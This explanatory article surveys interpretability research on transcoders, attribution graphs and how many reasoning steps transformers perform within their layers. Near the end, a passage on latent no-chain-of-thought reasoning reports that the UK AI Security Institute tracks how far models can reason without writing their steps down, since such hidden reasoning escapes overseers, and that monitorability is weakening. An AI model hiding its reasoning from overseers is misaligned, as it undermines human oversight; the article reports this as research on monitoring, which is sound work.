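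Shortcuts are still possible in larger models, even though a shallow network usually needs far more neurons than a deep one to compute the same function. The transcoder's sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at each token, and the total number of features can be much larger. A lookup table with millions of entries therefore incurs little penalty if only a few are active at a time. The table still has to fit into the transcoder, which limits what it can replace.

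### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the penalty encourages shortcuts in language models, it should increase the number of active features in early layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, which they also trained on all layers at once, the numbers were similar across layers.

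In other cross-layer transcoders, active features aren't concentrated in the first layer. In the one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features averaged 10, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16 and falling to 0.9 in the last layer. In the joint replication, the number also generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers.

All three have few features in the last layers. For Qwen3, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the later outputs. Ease of imitation doesn't explain the pattern, since around 25% of the variation in the last layers' outputs remained unexplained when every layer had an equal number of features. They also found more active features in the first few layers than the difficulty of imitating those layers would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3. They see this as consistent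 with Lange and colleagues' explanation.

Lange's team also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using transcoders that other researchers had trained. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, prompts written by hand and sentences from the internet. Lange's team gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from features in the first layer, then the first two layers, and so on. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers included. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

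The shift towards early layers is weaker evidence of missing steps than it may appear, because the count assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature reads. If layers 2 to 20 computed a feature together, the count would still assign its entire contribution to layer 2. So even a completely faithful graph would show some shift towards early layers.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a case where the important features stayed in later layers. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and gave the model the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" was in layer 9 of 12. MLPs in that part of the model also perform much of the computation in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found for such sentences.

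The transcoder placed the computation in plausible layers, but its individual features behaved differently from the neurons in that circuit. The neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year, whatever it is. Goodfire's strongest feature mainly favoured numbers above 60, even when the starting year was 90, and another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14.

### Two readings of the MIT licence

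The choice of transcoder can also change what researchers conclude about a model. The MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% confidence, and Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had memorised the text.

Per-layer transcoders revealed two groups of features in late layers. One raises the score of any form of the verb "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and favours more verbs in that tense. Together the two groups produce "sell". On this reading, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

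In the cross-layer graph, a feature for "sell" is connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. This graph suggests that the model looks up a memorised sequence and makes little use of grammar.

The present-tense features were active in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 new prompts without such lists. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

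These experiments show that the features respond to grammar and influence the model's output, which makes pure memorisation unlikely. They don't show how the model itself activates the features, so they can't confirm the rest of the per-layer graph. The two transcoders also came from different training efforts, so the cross-layer one might have missed these features for reasons unrelated to its design. Lange replied that the training objective makes such gaps systematic, and said the team was working on more cases. Lange also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised text, which is unexplained because such text should be the easiest kind for a lookup table.

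### Per-layer transcoders can invent mechanisms too

Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer does this with two neurons per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

When the training data were random, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and output the answer directly, which reduced the penalty because one feature was active instead of three. The original layer has no such memorisation mechanism and processes the list like any other.

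The MIT licence appears so often in online text that a transcoder of either type could memorise it in the same way. A memorisation feature in a graph may therefore come from the transcoder's training, even if the model has no such mechanism.

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder's errors are limited because each layer's features have to reproduce the result of that layer alone, which leaves less room for a method different from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because features from earlier layers can supply part of a later layer's output. It can leave out an entire step, as in the XOR network, whereas a per-layer transcoder mainly risks misdescribing what happens within a layer.

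### Does a missing step matter if the predictions are right?

The shortcut makes no errors on the 16 inputs of the XOR network, but it can fail on others. This makes it a problem even by the standard of some researchers who object that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For example, when a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, e is 2 in the real network and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1. The four shortcut features described earlier all output 0. The real network adds the two halves before applying a threshold, so a large value in one half can make up for a missing value in the other.

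That example uses a shortcut written by hand rather than the trained transcoder, but it shows how two methods that agree on all the training data can differ elsewhere. Lange accepts unfamiliar inputs as a useful test but argues that faithfulness requires more. Two networks might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other. This may not matter for predicting outputs, but it matters a great deal for counting a model's steps.

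A more serious limitation is the size of the example. With four true-or-false inputs, a table of every case has only 16 entries. With 40, it would have about a trillion, too many to fit into any transcoder, which might force the transcoder to learn intermediate steps. However, real text covers only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a table of the common cases could still handle much of it. The XOR result proves that a cross-layer transcoder can hide a step, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

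### Cutting the connection between two layers

Lange and colleagues propose distinguishing cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit by cutting the connection between the layers. The experimenter stops the earlier layer's results from reaching the later layer, but leaves them in the residual stream for the final output. Disabling a neuron isn't enough to tell the two apart, because it can damage the result in either case. In the network of scattered AND gates, cutting the connection would change nothing, since no layer uses another's results. In the XOR network, i is always 0 without the first layer's results.

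The test is easy in the XOR network because each value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, the experimenter first has to find the direction that carries the intermediate feature, and other layers may pass on the same information by another route. Amplification is also difficult to test for, because cutting a link in the Copenhagen chain might weaken the later features without showing that they represent a new step. Blocking only the Denmark features from reaching the later Copenhagen features, and the reverse, would be a clearer test for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the model contains that loop.

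If a layer's neurons clearly affect the output but the transcoder has no active features there, the transcoder is probably representing that layer's computation with features in other layers. A large difference between the per-layer and cross-layer graphs for the same prompt is another warning sign, and a reason to check with an intervention.

### Changing the training

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately, then add the lengths. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N instead of √N. One researcher who informally tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The penalty also became harder to tune, because the lengths of the decoder vectors varied more. The tanh function may partly explain why the distribution changed little. Once it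 levels off, a longer total length adds almost nothing to the penalty, however the lengths are combined.

Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. A transcoder for an 80-layer model would then need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240. Lindsey and colleagues had already listed a limited range as an open question, mainly as a way to save computing resources. The limit would prevent the longest shortcuts, but two steps in neighbouring layers could still merge. A feature that really spans 20 layers would become a chain of several features, which would increase path length unnecessarily.

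Olah suggests comparing how the transcoder and the model respond to small changes in their input. During training, this adds a penalty for any difference between the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2$$

Here v is a random direction, and each J is a matrix that gives the change in output for a small change in input. In the absolute-value example, this removed the invented memorisation feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend forcing an exact match in real models, because superposition adds small responses that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

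The same idea, applied layer by layer, would expose the shortcut in the XOR network. When the answer is true, a small increase in e raises the real second layer's output by the same amount. The cross-layer transcoder has no active features in that layer, so its estimate of the output wouldn't change. Olah tested the method only on a single layer, so it's still unknown whether it would work for a cross-layer transcoder trained on a language model.

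## How intermediate concepts lead to one another

Sometimes algebra alone shows that a model needs an intermediate step. For example, no single feature can detect a given sum directly from the two numbers being added. Recalling a fact may not need an intermediate step. A model can work out the capital of the state containing Dallas by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it could also memorise that the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals is "Austin".

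### Why a feature for "sum = 5" needs an earlier step

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt such as "calc: 36+59=", attention copies information about both numbers to the "=" token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this limits what a feature there can detect in one step. If x is the first number and y the second, the feature's input before its threshold is

$$p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$$

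where u(x) is the first number's contribution, v(y) is the second's, and b is a constant. An input of this form is called affine. Suppose the feature fires for 1+4 and 2+3. The same contributions also make up its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4:

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2b = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If the threshold is 1 and both inputs on the left are 1.5, the two on the right also add up to 3, so at least one of them is above 1. The feature must therefore fire for 1+3 or 2+4, even though neither sum is 5. The paper calls this the parallelogram constraint, and it holds whatever the weights are.

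Two steps get around this. First, each feature detects one pair of digits. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1.5 that receives 1 when the first number is 1, and another 1 when the second is 4, fires only for 1+4. Six such features cover every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Second, a feature in a later layer can fire whenever any of the six does. The XOR network described earlier has two neurons for each XOR for the same reason, because a single neuron that fired when only a is true and when only b is true would also have to fire either when both are true or when neither is.

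The constraint can also apply to rough sums. A single feature can detect that a sum is above 50 by adding the two numbers and setting its threshold at 50. But it can't detect in one step that a sum is near 92, because a feature that fired for 20+72 and 72+20 would also have to fire for 20+20 or 72+72.

The constraint applies only to features. The model could still answer correctly without a feature for the sum if each of the six pair features raised the score of "5" directly. The argument also depends on attention bringing each number over separately. A head could combine the numbers itself if its attention to one depended on the other, much as some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compared a banana with its colour.

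### Parallel paths to 95

For 36+59, the attribution graph splits the problem into paths that run side by side. Two of them show the method most clearly:

- The ones-digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of endings, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this activates features for a sum ending in 5.
- The low-precision path starts from features for the rough size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92.

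Among numbers ending in 5, only 95 is within six of 92, so the two results together determine the answer. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

The researchers checked the graph by reversing groups of features, setting each feature to the negative of its normal activation. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the later steps of the ones-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. This may be a coincidence, since reversing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the low-precision path and left the ones digit unchanged. The two paths are therefore largely independent until they meet near the end.

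The ones-digit path passes through five groups of features in sequence: a number ending in 9, adding a number that ends in 9, the pair of 6 and 9, a sum ending in 5, and a sum ending in 95. The low-precision path runs in parallel, so it adds computation without making the sequence longer. Ameisen and colleagues also found that almost no features represent the full answer until the very last layers.

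A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), shows that the model uses the same features in other tasks. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. In a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9" by default. Signs that the calculation continues activate other features, which use the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27.

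### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The paper's best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital then activate features that make the model say "Austin". The question has only two hops, but a route from the word "Dallas" through Texas to the output has four links because the graph has separate nodes for recognising Dallas and for preparing to say "Austin".

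A more direct route also leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

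They then replaced the intermediate concept by suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". It can't have memorised that answer for a question about Dallas, so the later steps must use whichever state the features represent. Some other swaps needed stronger activation, mainly when the new features didn't stand for a US state.

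The swap shows that the model can get its answer through the intermediate concept, but not how much the direct route normally contributes. The example is also not typical, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Ruling out a memorised answer

Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that a model took two steps. Removing parts of the question is one way to rule out a shortcut. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then to Yoko Ono. If a model also answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it is probably guessing a popular answer. If it gives that answer to "The spouse of Imagine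 is", it is relying on an association between the song and Ono.

Discarding both kinds removed 10% to 14% of the 82,020 questions in the dataset, depending on the model. This filter can also discard too much. A model may well complete "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", and the filter would then reject the Dallas question even if the model also uses Texas as an intermediate step.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where Johansson's name often appears near "United States" could answer it without identifying the year.

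Synthetic facts give the strictest control because no text from earlier training can contain them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned such facts through finetuning. They failed to combine two synthetic facts but could combine a synthetic fact with one learned before finetuning. This success is good evidence that the models carried out two steps, since the synthetic entity and the answer had never appeared together in training.

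The failure probably doesn't come from a lack of layers, because the same models had enough for the mixed questions. A bridge entity may need to appear in many different facts before a model can use it as an intermediate step, but the cause is still unknown.

Filters and synthetic facts can show that a model combined two facts, but not which activations carried the intermediate result. The California swap tests this directly, but only for one prompt at a time. Finding Texas in the activations is weaker evidence than any of these, because a model may represent a concept without using it.

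### Where in the stack each hop happens

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether mentioning Stevie Wonder indirectly increased the model's internal recall of him. For the second, they checked whether stronger recall led the model to make better use of its stored information about him. For some types of relation, the model seemed to perform both hops in more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second, so the extra layers that usually come with size didn't reliably help with the second hop.

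Biran and colleagues then looked for the layers involved with Patchscopes, a method that takes a vector from one prompt and inserts it into another prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. If the model starts writing about John Lennon, the vector represented him. They applied this method at every layer to the last token of "Imagine" and the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

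| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at end of first entity | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears before the answer. But the distance between the two hops doesn't grow with layer count: it is about nine layers in the 40-layer model and less than four in the 80-layer one. These distances are approximate, because the method found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%, so the two averages come from partly different questions.

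Information also has to travel from "Imagine" to the last token. The researchers blocked attention between the two in windows of seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. Using this test together with two ways of reading the activations, they detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

The bridge entity also became readable at the last token, but in three of the four Llama models it did so later, on average, than the answer. If the model passed "John Lennon" to the last token and then looked up his wife there, the bridge entity should have become readable first. Either Patchscopes missed early traces of the bridge entity, or these models often reach the answer in another way.

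### When the second hop comes too late

Sometimes a model can recall both facts separately but can't answer the question that combines them. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop was finishing too late. If the bridge entity appears only after the layer that stores the second fact, the model can no longer retrieve that fact. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the answer was wrong. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it appeared at layer 11.9 for wrong answers and 8.9 for correct ones.

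They tested the idea with a technique they call back-patching:

1. They ran the question and saved the vector at one token after a late layer.
2. They ran the same question again and inserted the vector at the same token, but at an earlier layer.
3. The model continued from there, so the vector passed through some of the layers a second time.

For 32% to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The procedure gives the model extra sequential steps, as a looped transformer does, and lets information from late layers reach knowledge stored in early ones, without adding knowledge to the weights.

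The success rate probably overestimates how often lateness was the problem. A question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the second layer is below the first. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. The result still supports the idea that facts are stored in particular layers. A 40-layer model might have more than enough layers for two hops and still fail if the fact needed for the second hop is stored in layer 10 and the first hop finishes in layer 12.

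### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

With longer chains, the neat order breaks down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. If each hop waited for the one before, the final answer should become readable at a later layer as the chain gets longer. In Llama 3 8B, the opposite happened:

| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
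|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

These are averages over questions the model answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer is readable at an earlier layer than even the first intermediate answer. The researchers call this layer-order inversion and argue that it rules out hop-by-hop reasoning as a general explanation. They propose instead that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer.

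Part of the effect may come from guessing. For instance, a question that asks for a continent has so few possible answers that an early match could be a guess based on the wording. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers. The researchers still found the inversion after filtering out suspicious results, but filtering for noise wouldn't remove a correct guess.

To test whether the model uses the early answer, Liu and colleagues replaced single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, changing early-layer activations at the last tokens did more harm than changing them at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, changing them at the last tokens did much less harm. So in the model with the clearest inversion at four hops, the early answer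 seems to contribute little, and processing at the subject matters more. The study shows convincingly that the order in which concepts become readable isn't the order of a circuit's steps, but it doesn't establish that Llama 3 8B skips the intermediate steps.

### Do longer chains use more layers?

If each hop took its own layers, a ten-hop question should use more layers than a two-hop one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short family stories of two to ten hops. In a two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The prompt contains all the facts and the answer is a single token, so the questions differ mainly in their number of hops.

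They first applied the logit lens to models with 12 to 48 layers. In all of them, words for family relations became readable around two-thirds of the way up. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for every story length. In some of the larger ones, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on easier stories began to rise several layers earlier than on harder ones. Layer count alone doesn't separate the two groups, since Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have 28 layers.

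The final layers can also lose a correct answer that earlier layers had reached. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often output a blank instead. The paper attributes this partly to the unfamiliar prompt format.

They then changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and used activation patching to follow the information through the layers. If patching at the changed word restores the original answer, the information is still there, and if patching at the last token restores it, the information has already arrived. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last token earlier, though not in a second set of stories with more varied relations. These models seem to handle longer chains by starting earlier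 rather than finishing later.

Finetuning on the task made the relationship clearer. The researchers trained some GPT-2 and Pythia models by adjusting only the attention matrices, using a method called LoRA, and others by adjusting all the weights. Both kinds learned to solve new stories of up to ten hops, and they began combining relations earlier and finished later when the story was longer. They also seemed to work out partial results before reaching the question, since the words for later relations in a story came to hold information about earlier ones.

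The fully finetuned models used a much larger share of their layers for this, and accuracy on longer stories rose at later layers. They also lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which the LoRA models could still solve. The researchers suggest that a model that already uses its full depth for ten hops has no layers left for longer chains. On that view, general language models use many of their layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens, which leaves fewer for long chains.

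The hop counts in these stories are somewhat inflated. Adding a brother or sister to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, and the longest stories contain many siblings because the family trees have only three generations. A model may therefore solve a ten-hop story in far fewer than ten steps. Curth and colleagues still find more adaptation than earlier studies did. One of those studies, by Csordás, Manning and Potts, found no sign that models use later layers to combine partial results.

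### How many hops models manage without writing them down

Questions that require models to recall facts are much harder than family stories. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out a chain of thought. Greenblatt combined facts that rarely occur together and chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

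Gemini 3 Pro, the best model available in January 2026, answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The same study's scores for Gemini 3 Pro came from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as meaningless filler. Without the filler, the model got only 46% and 18%. Filler adds no depth, so a lack of layers can't have caused all of the failures on three-hop questions.

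Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table of the possible facts for each hop, so that it only had to find matching entries. With the tables and the problem repeated in the prompt, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model therefore has enough layers to follow a chain of four hops. Recalling each fact from its weights at the right layer seems to be the harder part.

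Models do much better when they can recall the facts in parallel. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one more hop, accuracy fell to 36% and 7%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

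The figures for Gemini are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

More recent models can do much more in a single pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks this because overseers can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition maths student an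 estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

The minutes a student spends on a problem can't be converted into hops, because a long problem may involve many calculations that a model can do in parallel. If GPT-6 Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki has said, the model must be getting much more out of each layer, so the improvement probably doesn't come mainly from extra layers.

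## How many reasoning steps fit into one layer

A transformer can complete several reasoning steps in one layer because the layer processes every token position at once, but whether it does so depends on the task. Researchers can compare steps with layers by using puzzles that have a known number of steps, such as following links through a graph. On some of these puzzles, small transformers take one step per layer. On others, three layers are enough for eight or even 27 steps.

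### One level of a tree per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges in random order, each as a parent followed by a child, then gives the goal, which is a leaf, and the root. The model outputs the path from root to goal one node at a time. At every fork, it has to work out in a single forward pass which branch leads to the goal. The model got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

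The model starts at the goal and climbs. Suppose the path is 3 → 7 → 12 → 5 and the model has just reached node 3:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of 5 also holds 12, and the position of 12 also holds 7. The goal, 5, reaches the last position in the same layer.
2. In layer 2, the last position attends to the edge that ends in 5 and copies the parent, 12.
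3. In layer 3, it attends to the edge that ends in 12 and copies 7.

Node 7 is a child of node 3, so the model outputs 7. Each further layer can climb one more edge, so six layers can climb at most five edges.

On this account, the head in layer 4 should write only the node three edges above the goal, and so on for the other layers. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

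For longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel and stores the results at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. If the last position holds the route from the goal up to node B, and a comma holds the route from B up to A, one attention step can join the two and move several edges at once. Replacing what these spare positions held after layer 4 had no effect for paths of up to four edges, very little for five, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore takes one step per layer only on short paths.

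### Programs that fix the number of layers

The rule also holds, with a qualification, for programs written in RASP, a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced. RASP has one kind of instruction that moves information between positions, as attention does, and another that computes something at each position separately, as an MLP does. A programmer can work out the minimum number of layers a transformer would need to run a given RASP program.

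*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) includes reversing a word among its examples. To reverse "cat", with positions numbered from 0, position 0 has to copy the letter at position 2. Finding that position requires the length of the word, which is available only through attention. An MLP then calculates the position by subtraction, and a second attention step copies the letter. The second attention step needs the result of the first, so the program takes two layers. If the program also had to count the vowels, another head in layer 1 could do that without adding a layer.

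*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can practise on models whose circuits they already know. The compiler assigns instructions to layers by a rule of thumb, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the resulting models often have more layers than they need. The layer count can therefore overstate how many steps must run one after another, even in a model built from a known program.

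In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that evaluates logical expressions by applying one layer repeatedly. Each pass replaces all the innermost brackets with their values. For ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass turns both inner brackets into 1, and the second computes 1 AND 1. The three operations take only two passes because the OR and the NOT don't depend on each other. An expression nested d levels deep takes d passes, however many operations each level contains.

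After training on expressions one and two levels deep, the network evaluated deeper ones perfectly. But it handles one level per pass largely because its designers built the position encoding to pick out the innermost brackets. An ordinary transformer isn't restricted to one level per pass.

### Eight links in three layers

Suppose a prompt describes a chain of eight links, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I, and asks where the chain from A ends. Each node's position starts with a pointer to the next node. A model could follow the pointers one at a time, as in the tree. A quicker method, pointer doubling, has every position replace its pointer with the pointer it finds at the node it points to:

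$$p_{l}(x) = p_{l-1}\big(p_{l-1}(x)\big)$$

Here $p_l(x)$ is the node that x points to after l layers. The end of the chain, I, points to itself.

| | A points to | C points to | E points to | G points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F | H |
| After 1 layer | C | E | G | I |
| After 2 layers | E | G | I | I |
| After 3 layers | I | I | I | I |

An attention head can follow a pointer if its query contains the node pointed to, its keys contain each position's own node, and its values contain the pointers.

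In a task with eight hops, the answer depends on seven lookups with either method. Following the chain does them one after another, while doubling does four in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third, so its longest chain of lookups has three links. Doubling also takes extra work, because the route isn't yet known in the first layer and every position has to build shortcuts, including those that turn out to be irrelevant.

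### A theorem about hops

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, studied doubling with an extended version of the induction task. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The last "b" before it was followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c". They proved that a transformer with one head per layer can perform k hops with

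$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Eight hops take five, because the model needs two layers to find the first link and three to double it. By this formula, 20 layers would be enough for more than 500,000 hops, given a long enough text. The proof allows each layer to compute any function at each position, which a real MLP of limited size can't do.

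Transformers can learn this method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 letters. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results in the proof, so the trained networks seem to use much the same method.

By contrast, Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a limited memory, need k layers for k hops unless they are very wide. A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps similarly needs to write at least k tokens.

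### Can a transformer do better than doubling?

The same paper also argues that a transformer can't manage long chains with far fewer layers, by treating attention as communication between computers. In a model called massively parallel computation, the input is split among many machines, none of which can store all of it. In each round, every machine can do any computation on its own data, but it can send and receive only a limited amount. Such machines can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. A very shallow transformer for k hops would therefore let the machines solve the same task in very few rounds.

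That would contradict the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture, which concerns N nodes that form either one large ring or two rings of half the size. It holds that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell the two cases apart. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers needed for k hops must grow at least in proportion to log k, provided that the number of heads times the width stays well below k. This condition is needed because a wide enough vector could hold the entire text, and a single MLP could then work out the answer.

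The conjecture is still unproved, but *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (October 2026) calls it widely believed. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (October 2026) describes a way around it for graphs that come with a drawing, where each node's coordinates provide extra information. That doesn't affect k hops, because the text contains no coordinates. A proof would be a major breakthrough, because showing that any such problem in P needs a growing number of rounds would separate P from NC¹, as *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains. NC¹ is the class of problems that logarithmic-depth Boolean circuits with two-input gates can solve.

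*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit that needs no conjecture. It shows that L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if the heads, width and bits per number, multiplied together, are at most

$$n^{2^{-4L}}$$

for a text of n tokens. For two layers, this is the 256th root of n. With a million tokens it comes to about 1.06, so the theorem excludes no model of practical size.

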